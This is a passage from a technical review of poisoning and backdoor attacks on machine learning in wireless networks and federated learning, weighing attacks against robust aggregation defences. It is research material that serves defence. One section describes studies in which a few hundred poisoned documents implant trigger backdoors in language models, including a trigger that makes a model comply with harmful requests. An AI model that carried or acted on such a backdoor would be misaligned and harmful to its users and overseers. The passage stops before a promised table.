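Davaslioglu and Sagduyu (2019), in *Trojan Attacks on Wireless Signal Classification with Adversarial Machine Learning*, planted a backdoor in a network that recognises modulation, the scheme a signal uses to encode bits. A security system might use such a network to admit only signals with one permitted scheme. The trigger was a small shift in the signal's phase, its position in the wave cycle. They applied this shift to some recordings of one scheme (16-QAM), labelled them as another (8-PSK) and trained the network on these along with unaltered recordings.

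With 100 poisoned samples, 10 per cent of the total, the network misclassified over 90 per cent of the rotated 16-QAM signals as 8-PSK at every noise level tested. Even with 400 poisoned samples, its accuracy on ordinary signals stayed close to normal, so a routine accuracy test would not reveal the attack. The set-up favoured the attacker, since the network had only two schemes to tell apart and a real channel also rotates the phase, by an amount that changes as the sender moves. Receivers commonly correct for this rotation, and the correction might remove the trigger.

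Davaslioglu and Sagduyu then tried three defences. They first rotated the training signals at random, hoping that rotation would no longer work as a trigger. This cut accuracy on clean signals from 80 to 52 per cent at one noise level, and rotating the incoming signals as well cut it to 37 per cent.

The other two defences try to detect poisoned samples from the values that the network's last hidden layer computes for each sample. The first, a statistical test for outliers, separated poisoned from clean samples when there were 480 poisoned samples per class, but not when there were 48. The second compresses the values to two or three dimensions, where the samples form clusters, and draws a boundary between them. It was over 98 per cent accurate with only 80 poisoned samples. But the algorithm that drew the boundary appears to have learned from samples already labelled as clean or poisoned,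 and a defender with such labels could delete the poisoned samples without using this method.

### Language models and the 250-document result

Telecom researchers also want to use language models in the network. Bui, Trinh and Kim (2025), in *Trustworthy GenAI over 6G*, describe telecom models that learn from protocol specifications, performance logs and user data, and help with scheduling and anomaly detection. They warn that a small fraction of corrupted data could implant a backdoor, but their case study tests manipulated inputs, not poisoned training data.

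The best measurements concern general-purpose models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The amount of training text scaled with model size, at about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, though some of the smaller models got half or double that amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text and a trigger phrase, followed by several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

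The backdoor's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training text. It worked at every model size tested with 250 documents and failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's.

In the threshold detector, by contrast, 250 false samples in an idle set of a million would move the threshold by only 0.0025 decibels. The difference probably arises because honest samples bring the average back towards its true value, whereas honest documents rarely contain the trigger and so do little to remove the model's response to it.

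Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task, where a trigger made a model comply with harmful requests. More training on clean text weakened the language-switching backdoor only slowly, at a rate that varied with how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data. An operator therefore can't count on later training to remove a backdoor.

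The 250-document figure may not apply to telecom models, because it was measured for only one behaviour, producing gibberish, which is easy to measure and notice. A backdoor that made a model recommend a slightly wrong antenna setting might need more documents, or fewer. Outsiders also can't edit an operator's logs as easily as they can put text on the public web. But a developer who adapts a general-purpose model may inherit a backdoor from the web text it was trained on.

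The result can't be extended to forecasters and signal classifiers either. Zheng and Li varied the number of malicious stations, and Davaslioglu and Sagduyu varied the number of poisoned samples, but neither pair varied the size of the whole training set. Their experiments therefore don't show whether the amount of poisoned data or its share of the training set was decisive.

For a telecom model, a contractor may be a more realistic attacker than a stranger on the web. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) considers a company that supplies a small part of the fine-tuning text but has no control over the training or the model's later inputs. The trigger is an emotional writing style instead of a fixed phrase. A developer who scans the training text for odd recurring strings could find the trigger that Souly and colleagues used, but would probably miss an emotional style.

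### Provenance records

Provenance records document where data came from and who has changed or labelled them. *Quantum-Based Solutions for Security Enhancement in Open Radio Access Networks* (Ngo, Raveendranathan and colleagues, 2026) recommends protecting these records with digital signatures that can withstand quantum computers, and also checking the training data themselves. Each base station might sign its measurements with a secret key, and each labeller might sign their labels the same way. The training software would reject any record without a valid signature, so an intruder who got into the database but had no key could no longer alter records unnoticed. If an operator caught one labeller cheating, it could delete everything with that labeller's signature and retrain, instead of distrusting the whole set.

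A signature proves who produced a record and that nobody has changed it since, but the record can still be false or misleading. In the over-the-air attack, the sensor measures a real signal from the attacker's transmitter and would sign an accurate reading of it. A malicious base station like Zheng and Li's would sign its invented traffic figures with a valid key. To detect either attack, the operator needs a second source, such as a sensor too far away to pick up the attacker's signal, or billing records that contradict the reported traffic.

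## Malicious participants in federated learning

In federated learning, the operator sees only the clients' model updates, so it can't filter the training records or check who signed them. A malicious client can train normally on poisoned data and send the resulting update. It can also skip the training and send arbitrary numbers as its update. This second attack, called model poisoning, gives the attacker much more freedom, because false records can change the result of normal training only to a limited extent.

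### How one client can set the average

Suppose ten clients return an update for a single parameter, and the server gives them equal weight. Nine honest clients send 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.4, which add up to 9 and average 1.0. If the tenth client sends -19, the average becomes

$$\frac{9-19}{10}=-1,$$

so the parameter moves as far as the honest clients wanted, but in the opposite direction. With $n$ clients and an honest sum of $H$, an attacker who wants the average to be $T$ sends $nT-H$. Hitting the target exactly requires knowing $H$. Late in training, however, honest updates are close to zero because the global model already fits most of the data, so $nT$ is a good approximation.

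Giving each client a smaller fixed weight doesn't help, because the attacker can send a proportionally larger number. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi et al., 2017) proves that no update rule based on a linear combination of the clients' updates tolerates even one Byzantine client. Standard federated averaging makes the attack easier, because it weights clients by the number of examples they report. If nine honest clients have 1,000 examples each and all send 1, an attacker who claims 9,000 examples gets half the weight and needs to send only -3 to bring the average to -1.

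The simplest countermeasure is to limit the size of each update. If the server shrinks any update larger than 1.5 to that size, the -19 becomes -1.5 and the average is 0.75. The attacker can then slow the training but no longer reverse it. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ENTENTE*, tested such a limit on intrusion detectors that several organisations train jointly from their network logs. With one detector and dataset, the limit kept the attack's success rate below 10 per cent. Without it, the attack succeeded more often, and very large updates could prevent the training from finishing.

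### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of outliers. The *median* sorts the clients' values for each parameter and takes the middle one, or the average of the middle two. The *trimmed mean* drops a fixed number of values at each end and averages the rest.

*Krum*, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, compares whole updates and selects the one closest to its neighbours. In the slightly adapted form that *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) analyses, the server expects at most $f$ malicious clients among $n$ and chooses update $x_{k^*}$, where

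$$k^*=\arg\min_j\sum_{i\in N_j}\lVert x_j-x_i\rVert^2$$

and $N_j$ contains the $n-f$ updates nearest to $x_j$, including $x_j$ itself. In the example, $n$ is 10 and $f$ is 1. With the attacker at -19, an update of 1.0 has a score of 0.42 and the attacker's has a score above 3,000, so Krum selects 1.0.

The attacker can also send 0.6, the same value as one of the honest clients. The rules then give these results:

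| Rule | Tenth client sends -19 | Tenth client sends 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | -1.0 | 0.96 |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mean without the highest and lowest value | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The trimmed mean is 0.95 whether the attacker sends -19 or 0.6. When the attacker sends -19, the server drops it and the honest 1.4, and the remaining eight values average 0.95. When the attacker sends 0.6, the server drops one of the two 0.6s and the 1.4, which leaves the same eight values. The attacker therefore does just as much harm by sending 0.6, which doesn't stand out. Krum does worse against 0.6, because the extra 0.6 makes 0.9 the update with the closest neighbours.

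### The assumptions behind robust rules

These rules fail if there are too many attackers. If two attackers send -19 alongside nine honest clients and the server still drops one value at each end, one -19 remains and the trimmed mean is -1.27. The median is harder to break. With eight attackers among 17 clients, it falls to 0.6, the lowest honest value, and it takes a ninth attacker to pull it outside the honest range. According to *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022), the original version of Multi-Krum, a variant of Krum, requires $f<(n-2)/2$, where $f$ is the number of attackers and $n$ the number of clients, while an adapted version requires only $f<n/2$. With ten clients, the original tolerates at most three attackers and the adapted version four. Real operators rarely know how many attackers there are. According to *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant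 SGD* (2018), Krum must be given this number in advance, while the median doesn't need it.

The rules also assume that honest updates resemble one another. The guarantee in *Fixing by Mixing* bounds the distance between the rule's output $R$ and the honest average $\bar x$ by

$$\lVert R-\bar x\rVert^2\le\kappa\,V,$$

where $V$ is the variance of the honest updates. For the adapted Krum, $\kappa=6\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$. In the ten-client example, $\kappa$ is 6.75 and $V$ is about 0.047, so the result must lie within 0.56 of the honest average. If the honest updates were ten times as far apart, the permitted error would be ten times as large. The guarantee is therefore weakest in a network whose cells have very different traffic. Finally, the server must see each client's update separately, which it can't do with secure aggregation or over-the-air aggregation.

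### Small changes in the same direction

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch et al., 2019) describes an attack that exploits the spread of honest updates by making limited changes to many parameters at once. A simplified calculation shows why this can defeat Krum. Suppose a model has $d$ parameters, and the honest values for each vary independently with standard deviation $\sigma$ around their mean. The squared distance between two honest updates is then about $2d\sigma^2$. An attacker who sends the honest mean minus $z\sigma$ for every parameter is at a squared distance of about $(1+z^2)d\sigma^2$ from each honest update. With $z=0.5$, that is $1.25d\sigma^2$, so the malicious update is closer to the honest ones than they are to each other, and Krum selects it.

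An attacker can keep each change to a model update small compared with the normal differences between clients. These changes can still add up over many rounds because the attacker can push in the same direction every time, while honest clients' deviations mostly cancel out. The attacker can estimate the mean and standard deviation of honest updates from those that the clients under their control would have sent honestly.

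Fang and colleagues' *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) treats the attack as an optimisation problem in which the attacker, given the server's aggregation rule, looks for the updates that push the aggregated model furthest from where honest training would have taken it. For the trimmed mean in the ten-client example, the solution is any value of 0.6 or less, because no single value can push the result below 0.95. With real models, attacks designed this way substantially raised the error rates of four robust methods on four datasets. Fang and colleagues also adapted two defences against data poisoning. One worked in some cases, but neither was reliable.

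### Fake base stations in traffic prediction

*Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based Wireless Traffic Prediction* applies model poisoning to a mobile network. Zhang, Fang and colleagues used Milan internet traffic from the Telecom Italia records that Zheng and Li also used. They picked 100 of the 10,000 grid cells at random and treated each as a base station that trains on its own traffic history. They then added fake base stations to the training, equal to 20 per cent of the number of real ones.

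The attacker doesn't know the honest stations' data or updates, or the server's aggregation rule. The fake stations receive only the global model, as every client does, and keep a base model $\hat\theta$, apparently the one from which training started. In each round they send

$$\theta_{\text{fake}}=\theta+s(\hat\theta-\theta),$$

where $\theta$ is the current global model and $s$ is a scaling factor. With $s=1$ they would send the base model itself. The attack starts at $s=10$ and increases the factor as long as this moves the fake model further from the global one. Since a larger factor always does, $s$ rises to almost 20.

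Under plain averaging, a scaling factor of 20 makes the global model diverge. If the fake stations make up a fifth of the average and the honest ones send no changes, the global model moves $0.2\times20=4$ times its distance to the base model. It ends up on the other side, three times as far away as before, and the distance triples again in the next round.

The study compares the attack with others under nine aggregation rules. The table gives the mean absolute error for five of these rules, with errors above 100 capped at 100. "Random" clients send random numbers. MPAF, an older attack with fake clients, also uses the difference between the initial and current models, but with a scaling factor of 1,000.

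| Rule | No attack | Random | MPAF | Zheng and Li's attack | Fake stations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.211 | 100 | 100 | 0.698 | 100 |
| Median | 0.211 | 0.212 | 0.211 | 0.217 | 100 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.211 | 0.211 | 0.212 | 0.239 | 100 |
| Krum | 0.221 | 0.225 | 100 | 0.225 | 100 |
| GLID | 0.211 | 0.211 | 0.211 | 0.212 | 72.383 |

The error also reached the cap with the other four rules under the new attack. With the median, the error was 0.229 at 5 per cent fake stations and 0.258 at 10 per cent, and it reached the cap at 20 per cent.

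GLID, the study's own defence, sets upper and lower limits for each parameter using the mean and standard deviation of all the stations' values. It discards values outside these limits and, among the rest, gives more weight to those closer to the mean. GLID stopped the older attacks almost completely, but against the fake stations it left an error of 72.383, which is over 300 times the normal level and makes the forecast useless.

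These results need checking before anyone relies on them. A median doesn't depend on how far away an extreme value is, so reducing the scaling factor from 1,000 to between 10 and 20 shouldn't turn a harmless attack into a highly damaging one, and nothing in the definitions of the two attacks explains the difference. Some of the error figures are also inconsistent. For GLID under the fake-station attack, the study reports a mean squared error of 27.528. This cannot be smaller than the square of the mean absolute error, which here is over 5,200, so at least one of the two figures must be wrong or on a different scale.

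The attack also depends on the server accepting the fake stations as clients. Zhang and colleagues argue that fake stations are cheap to build with open-source software or emulators. Such a station may deceive a phone, but it would also need valid credentials to join the operator's training group if the server checks for them.

### Poisoned data from clients that train normally

Some attackers control a client's data but not its software. In *PCDM*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this case with a diffusion model, a generator that learns to turn random noise into realistic data. Each malicious client trains the generator on its own images and adds a "poisoning vector" that distorts some of their features. It then replaces its training set with generated images that keep the original labels, and trains as usual. An earlier attack used a different kind of generator, whose images were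 so similar to one another that the resulting updates looked suspiciously alike. The diffusion model's images vary more, so the malicious updates are harder to distinguish from honest ones.

Sun and colleagues simulated 100 wireless clients, 20 of which took part in each of 200 rounds. With plain averaging and 30 per cent of clients malicious, accuracy fell from 98.7 to 97.1 per cent on handwritten digits and from 55.7 to 37.3 per cent on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Label flipping, a much simpler attack, reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 46.7 per cent.

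They then tested a larger model with three robust aggregation rules. Multi-Krum selects several updates with low Krum scores, while Krum selects only one. SignGuard filters updates by direction and size, and LASA does so separately for each layer of the network. The accuracies on CIFAR-100 were as follows.

| Rule | No malicious clients | 30% malicious clients |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 65.99% | 55.26% |
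| Multi-Krum | 52.66% | 50.68% |
| SignGuard | 63.64% | 56.83% |
| LASA | 63.96% | 61.15% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the attack is a substantial threat to every defence they tested, but it reduced accuracy under Multi-Krum by only 2 percentage points. However, Multi-Krum itself reduced accuracy by 13 points before there was any attack, and plain averaging gave a better model than Multi-Krum even with 30 per cent malicious clients. LASA was a much better compromise, losing about 2 points without an attack and another 3 with it. On the easier CIFAR-10 photographs, though, LASA lost 6 points to the attack, slightly more than plain averaging did.

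The experiment provides little evidence about radio models because its models classify images. Generating 3,000 images took about three minutes on a data-centre graphics processor, which a phone or sensor doesn't have. An attacker could train the generator on a server and distribute it to the malicious clients, as Sun and colleagues suggest.

In *WeiDetect*, Sameera K. M., Vinod P. and colleagues (2025) trained a federated intrusion detector across 20 clients to sort traffic into four types, such as VPN and Tor. Three of the clients were malicious. They altered samples of one type so that the current global model misclassified them, then trained on the altered samples with their correct labels.

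When the malicious clients altered 10 per cent of their samples of that type, the global model's recall for it (the share it recognised) fell from 76.1 to 3.6 per cent under plain averaging. Krum and Multi-Krum did no better against stronger versions of the attack, and their recall fell to zero when the clients altered 30 per cent. On a second dataset, the median and the trimmed mean produced worse models overall than plain averaging under the same attack. Their F1 scores, which combine missed detections and false alarms, were 87.6 and 88.8 per cent, compared with 91.8 per cent for averaging.

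Other results for intrusion detection depend heavily on how many clients are malicious and when the training stops. *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Edge Learning for Digital Twin 6G-enabled IoTs* (Ferrag, Kantarci and colleagues, 2023) reports that accuracy on non-identical data fell from 94.18 to 30.04 per cent when seven of the ten clients were malicious and labelled normal traffic as attacks. But accuracy varied greatly between rounds. It was 93.99 per cent in the ninth round and 30.04 per cent in the tenth, when the experiment ended. With three malicious clients, accuracy dropped to 72.66 per cent in the third round but ended at 94.00 per cent, almost the same as without an attack. An operator who keeps a separate test set could reject a bad round and restore the previous model.

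### Backdoors by model replacement

A client can also plant a backdoor, but training on triggered examples is rarely enough by itself. If one client out of ten sends a backdoored model, averaging shrinks its changes to a tenth of their size, and the other clients' updates soon erase them. *FedNIA* (Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif, 2025) found that with 50 clients, backdoored data from a single client hardly affected the global model, even under plain averaging.

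Bagdasaryan and colleagues' *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) solves the attacker's problem with *model replacement*, which uses the same arithmetic as the -19 in the ten-client example. The attacker trains a model $X$ that performs the normal task and also responds to the trigger. With equal weights and $n$ clients in the round, the attacker sends

$$w^t+n(X-w^t),$$

and the new global model becomes

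$$w^{t+1}=X+\frac1n\sum_{\text{honest }k}(w_k^{t+1}-w^t).$$

Averaging divides the attacker's change by $n$, which cancels the scaling and leaves all of $X$. The last term, the honest clients' contribution, is small once the model has almost finished training, so the attack works best then. A single round is enough to install the backdoor, and even a smaller scaling factor can work well.

The backdoor leaves average accuracy almost unchanged because ordinary test data don't contain the trigger. If a share $q$ of the test inputs do contain it, the measured accuracy is

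$$(1-q)A_{\text{normal}}+qA_{\text{trigger}}.$$

Suppose several operators train an interference detector that is 95 per cent accurate, and one of them trains it to ignore any jammer that transmits a certain faint tone. If one test recording in 1,000 contains the tone, and the detector gets all of those wrong, its measured accuracy falls by less than 0.1 percentage points. If no test recording contains the tone, its measured accuracy doesn't fall.

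An attack on a rare class can also go unnoticed in the overall accuracy, even without a trigger. In the traffic data that Sameera K. M. and colleagues used, Tor makes up about 1 per cent of the samples. A model that misclassified all Tor traffic would lose at most about 1 percentage point of overall accuracy, so the operator has to check the accuracy of each class separately.

The scaled update is much larger than an honest client's, so a size limit can stop the simplest form of model replacement. According to the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), attackers can get past such checks by also limiting the size and variance of their updates. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) considers model replacement less realistic than having several malicious clients submit backdoored updates over many rounds. Those clients need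 no special access and can avoid making one conspicuous change, but they have to keep taking part because a backdoor can fade when the other clients continue to train without it.

### When a rural cell looks like an attacker

An honest rural cell could take the place of the tenth client in the original example. The nine city cells want to raise a parameter by about 1.0, but the rural cell has its peak in the evening and sends -1.5. The average of all ten is 0.75, and the rural cell is 2.9 standard deviations below it. A server that rejects anything more than two standard deviations from the average would remove the rural cell but accept the attacker who sends 0.6, which is only 1.5 standard deviations away.

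If the server removes the rural cell in every round, the global model never learns the evening peak. The cell then receives a poor forecast, trains on data the model doesn't fit and sends another unusual update. The median and trimmed mean cause much the same problem without labelling anyone malicious, because a lone outlier has little or no effect on their results.

Recent detectors look at how a client's model behaves instead of how far its parameters are from the average. The server in WeiDetect tests every client's model on its own validation data, fits a probability curve to the scores and keeps a set number of clients with the highest values on the curve. WeiDetect kept recall at 74.6 per cent in the attack that reduced it to 3.6 per cent under plain averaging. However, the curve rises with the score, so the server could skip the curve and keep the same clients by taking those with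 the highest scores.

The method depends on the validation data. If the data come mostly from city cells, a good rural model will score badly. Sameera K. M. and colleagues acknowledge that honest clients with poor or scarce data can produce models that look like malicious ones, and they exclude both on purpose. The server also keeps a set number of clients, so it rejects some whenever more take part, even if all are honest.

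FedNIA, a defence against malicious clients, needs no validation data. The server feeds 100 random inputs into each client's model and records the values its layers compute. A second network, trained on the global model's values, tries to reconstruct each client's values. The server rejects clients whose reconstruction error is more than two standard deviations above the average. Hallaji and colleagues tested FedNIA on images, with data that differed between clients and up to 20 per cent of clients malicious. It withstood flipped labels, altered samples and backdoors better than the methods they compared it with. Without an attack, it eventually matched plain averaging on handwritten characters.

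They also state that exceeding the threshold does not prove malice. Cantelli's inequality, which they use to justify the threshold, limits the share of clients that can exceed it to

$$\frac{1}{1+2^2}=20\%,$$

whatever the distribution of the errors. In a group of 50 honest clients, the server could therefore reject as many as nine. If the errors followed a bell curve, it would reject about one.

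The same threshold can miss a large group of attackers, because they raise both the average and the standard deviation. Suppose the honest clients all have an error of 0 and a fifth of the clients are malicious, with an error of 1. The average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, which puts the threshold at 1, so the server rejects nobody. Real errors vary more, so the threshold might still catch some of the attackers. A test that stops at 20 per cent malicious clients doesn't measure how well the threshold works above that share.

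The published results make it hard to tell how often these detectors reject honest clients. The WeiDetect and FedNIA studies evaluate them mainly by the final model's performance, which can look good overall even when one rural cell gets bad forecasts. Sun and colleagues count wrongly rejected clients, but they combine the results into a score that gives 60 per cent of the weight to catching attackers and 40 per cent to accepting honest clients, so a detector that rejected every client would score 60 out of 100.

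A detector with a high score can still raise many false alarms when attackers are rare. If five of 100 clients are malicious, a detector that catches 90 per cent of the attackers and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the honest clients has a score of 90. On average, it rejects 4.5 attackers and 9.5 honest clients, so about two-thirds of the clients it rejects are honest.

An operator could reduce false alarms by comparing rural cells only with other rural cells, but an attacker would have more influence in these smaller groups. One malicious cell has 1 per cent of the votes in a network of 100 cells and a third of them in a group of three.

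## Training over the air and without a central server

Over-the-air aggregation and peer-to-peer training both make malicious updates harder to catch, because no single party receives every update separately.

### How the radio channel adds updates

In over-the-air aggregation, the devices transmit together and the radio channel adds their signals. If device $k$'s update for a given parameter is $x_k$, the server receives

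$$y=\sum_k h_k p_k x_k+z,$$

where $h_k$ describes how the channel changes the device's signal, $p_k$ is the factor by which the device scales the signal before sending it, and $z$ is noise. Each update therefore has a weight of $h_kp_k$. To make the weights equal, every device measures its own channel and sets $p_k=a/h_k$, with the same $a$ for all. This is a form of *power control*. The server divides what it receives by $na$, where $n$ is the number of devices, and gets

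$$\frac{y}{na}=\frac1n\sum_k x_k+\frac{z}{na}.$$

A larger $a$ reduces the noise, but the device with the weakest channel limits $a$. Suppose three devices have channel gains of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and none can scale its signal by more than 1. Then $a$ is at most 0.1, and the two stronger devices have to reduce their signals to match. If the weakest device doesn't transmit, $a$ can rise to 0.5 and the noise in the average falls by 70 per cent. *Over-the-Air Federated Learning* (Azimi-Abarghouyi, Fischione and Huang, 2025) describes this version of the rule and warns that it can bias the model against devices with poor channels.

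Training over the air can save a lot of bandwidth, since 1,000 devices need one transmission slot per parameter instead of 1,000. But the signals must arrive together, and their phases must stay stable during the transmission. Azimi-Abarghouyi and colleagues consider the method most natural within one cell, factory floor or similar area. Today's network protocols are designed to keep devices' signals apart, so adding the method would take more than a simple software change.

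### Why a louder device counts for more

In the earlier example, nine honest clients sent updates that added up to 9. If a tenth client sends -19 and the updates are combined over the air, the server receives only their sum, -10. It would also receive -10 if ten clients each sent -1. The median is 1.0 in the first case and -1 in the second, so the server can't calculate the median from the sum. It can discard the round if -10 is implausible, but it can't identify which device to exclude, so the attacker can spoil the next round too.

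The server also relies on each device to follow the power rule. A device whose channel is ten times as strong as the weakest one should transmit at no more than a tenth of its maximum amplitude. If it transmits at full amplitude, its update can count ten times as much, so that sending -1.9 has the same effect as sending -19.

In over-the-air training, devices send larger values as stronger signals, so the transmitter's maximum power limits the attack. Ordinary federated averaging has no such limit unless the server imposes one. An attacker with the weakest channel has little to gain while honest updates are large, because sending an honest update would already take nearly all its power. Late in training, when honest updates are close to zero, even this attacker has unused power for an attack.

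Attackers can do great damage without breaking the power rule. Martinez-Gost, Pérez-Neira and Lagunas (2025), in *Robust Over-the-Air Computation with Type-Based Multiple Access*, simulated 50 devices that jointly trained a classifier for handwritten digits. With three Byzantine devices, the classifier trained with plain over-the-air aggregation was only 10 per cent accurate, no better than guessing.

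*Rethinking Federated Learning Over the Air* (2025) reports that training with 100 clients stayed stable even when 60 per cent of them were malicious, a much more reassuring result than that of Martinez-Gost and colleagues. The results probably differ because these malicious clients had wrong labels in their training data, whereas Martinez-Gost and colleagues' attackers chose what to transmit.

### Sending in groups

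A server can recover some information by dividing the devices into groups and giving each group its own slot, so that it receives one sum per group and can compare the sums. According to *An Overview on Over-the-Air Federated Edge Learning* (2022), the geometric median of the group results (the point with the smallest total distance to them) stays close to the honest average if there are fewer attackers than half the number of groups. With six attackers among 40 devices, the server needs at least 13 groups, and so 13 slots per parameter instead of one. Receiving every update separately would take 40 slots.

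In *Byzantine-Resilient Over-the-Air Federated Learning under Zero-Trust Architecture*, Yao, Shi and colleagues (2025) try to use fewer groups. Their server computes its own update from a small, clean dataset and discards any group whose sum points in too different a direction from that update. A device's reputation rises when its group passes this check and falls when the group fails. After ten rounds, the server begins treating the devices with the lowest reputations as attackers and puts them in the same group, so that they spoil as few honest updates as possible.

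Grouping identified attackers together lets the server use more of the honest devices. If the server splits 40 devices, six of them malicious, into two groups at random, both groups contain an attacker about 98 per cent of the time. With five random groups of eight, an average of 1.2 groups contain no attacker, so about nine devices contribute. If the server has identified all six attackers, it can put them in one of two groups and use all 20 devices in the other.

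Yao and colleagues simulated this case with attackers transmitting at full power. On handwritten digits, when the attackers sent the reverse of the honest devices' combined update, the method's test accuracy was about 4.5 per cent higher than that of random grouping. It also needed 47.5 per cent fewer rounds to match random grouping's accuracy. On CIFAR-10 photographs, its accuracy was 5.9 to 7.1 per cent higher, depending on the attack. With total transmission time fixed, the method worked best with two groups and random grouping with five. The method therefore uses twice the radio time per round of plain over-the-air aggregation, while random grouping uses five times as much.

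The method requires the server to have clean data that represent the whole network and to know how many attackers there are. Each device also reports the size of its own update, which an attacker could falsify. Above all, the analysis assumes that attackers transmit only in their group's slot. A device that ignores the power rule could also ignore the timetable and add its signal to the clean group's sum.

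### Sending a histogram

Martinez-Gost and colleagues' defence, *type-based multiple access*, assigns each slot or frequency to a value instead of a device. Each device rounds its update to one of $L$ permitted values and transmits in that value's slot or on its frequency. The server uses the signal strength there to determine how many devices chose the value. It obtains a histogram of the updates without learning which device sent which update, and can then take a median or remove outliers.

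Suppose the permitted values in the ten-client example run from -2 to 2 in steps of 0.1. The attacker can no longer send -19. The most extreme choice, -2, appears as an isolated bar far from the honest values between 0.6 and 1.4, so the server can delete it. The server would still miss an attacker who sends 0.6, but that value does little harm.

In the experiment with 50 devices, this scheme kept accuracy almost as high as it was without an attack. However, it uses $L$ times as many slots per parameter as plain aggregation. The ten-client example needs 41 slots, about four times as many as ten separate transmissions would. The scheme saves bandwidth only when devices greatly outnumber values, as in a separate test of the averaging step with 10,000 devices and 256 values.

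Martinez-Gost and colleagues did not model attackers who raise their transmit power. A device transmitting at ten times the prescribed amplitude looks like ten devices sending the same value, enough to outnumber nine honest clients in a median. A filter that deletes isolated bars might still catch it.

Both defences have been tested only in simulations that assume devices know their channels exactly. With real timing and phase errors, honest devices' signals would also arrive too strong or too weak, which could hide an attacker or damage an honest device's reputation. The test models were small image classifiers, and Yao and colleagues' digit classifier has 23,860 parameters. The loss of individual updates affects any model, but the accuracy of these classifiers can't predict how well a channel estimator or traffic forecaster would withstand an attack.

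### Transmitters outside the training group

An attacker can interfere with over-the-air aggregation without being a client. *An Overview on Over-the-Air Federated Edge Learning* attributes the method's weakness against jamming and false signals to the lack of coding and encryption. In a conventional network, the server checks each update and ignores a forged one that lacks the right keys. In over-the-air aggregation, any signal $J$ that reaches the receiver in the right slot shifts the average by $J/(na)$. To push a parameter in a chosen direction, the attacker must match the timing and phase of the devices' signals. Without that precision, the signal acts as extra noise.

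Jamming also disrupts federated learning when each client sends its update separately. *Jamming Attacks on Federated Learning in Wireless Networks* (Shi and Sagduyu, 2022) studies sensors that jointly learn to classify radio signals. The jammer can block a limited number of clients per round, either when they send updates or when they receive the new global model. It chooses targets based on the expected accuracy of their local models or a ranking derived from its observations of the spectrum. This targeting did significantly more harm than the simpler jamming strategies tested. Jamming blocks updates rather than falsifying them, so the server can still average the rest, but the model loses information found only in the blocked clients' data.

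A jammer can also poison such sensors' training data over the air. Vo, Dayaratne and colleagues (2024), in *Security and Privacy of 6G Federated Learning-enabled Dynamic Spectrum Sharing*, consider this more practical than taking over the devices. They argue that an attacker would realistically control only a small share of the clients, often 0.1 to 1 per cent, whereas one jammer can affect every sensor within range. But the existing jammers they describe reach only 2 to 35 metres, so the attack depends on 6G networks having many devices in a small area.

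### How an error travels between neighbours

Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, write the averaging step of peer-to-peer training as

$$\theta_i^{+}=\sum_j w_{ij}\,\theta_j,$$

where the sum covers node $i$ and its neighbours. The weight of a link is $1/(1+d)$, with $d$ the number of neighbours of whichever end has more, and each node gives the remaining weight to its own model.

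In this example, five nodes form a line, A–B–C–D–E, and every link has a weight of one third. A is malicious and always sends a parameter that is 27 too high, while the others start with no error. If we ignore training for now, their errors grow as follows.

| After round | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 14 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 15.3 | 6.7 | 2 | 0.3 |

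The error spreads one hop per round. If the nodes only averaged, all four would eventually reach an error of 27. Honest training reduces the error, and how far the damage spreads depends on the size of that reduction. If training halves each honest node's error after every averaging step, the errors settle at about 5.6, 1.2, 0.25 and 0.06. If it removes only a tenth, they settle at 15.5, 9.1, 5.7 and 4.3, and even E ends up with a substantial error.

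Pan and Tang (2026), in *Beyond Passive Aggregation*, use the same ingredients to model how a backdoor spreads, which they compare to an epidemic. They derive an upper limit on the backdoor's strength that shrinks by a constant factor with every hop. They acknowledge that the constant factor is a simplification. A backdoor that honest training barely affects would spread much further.

The attacker's position also affects how much damage it does. If C is the malicious node instead of A, the average error of the four honest nodes after two rounds is 7.5 instead of 3.75. Gabrielli and Tolomei measure the effect of position with a score that adds up how much weight the honest nodes give to malicious ones, directly and through others, over the whole training run. Attackers placed by this score did a lot of damage in six types of network, even when honest nodes used robust aggregation. Many earlier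 studies placed attackers at random or by convenience, so they may have overstated how well defences work. The score assumes that the attacker knows the whole network and that its links stay fixed, which is rarely true of moving vehicles.

### Poisoned labels in a network of vehicles

In *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security*, Demir, Jafari and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 vehicles whose links changed as they moved. The vehicles, 94 of which had data, trained models to tell normal safety messages from those of an attacker who floods the network. Average accuracy was 68.1 per cent when vehicles trained alone and rose to 80.0 per cent when they exchanged models with their neighbours.

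The attacker then flipped labels in the training data of the vehicles that had been most accurate on their own. The table gives the average accuracy with peer-to-peer training.

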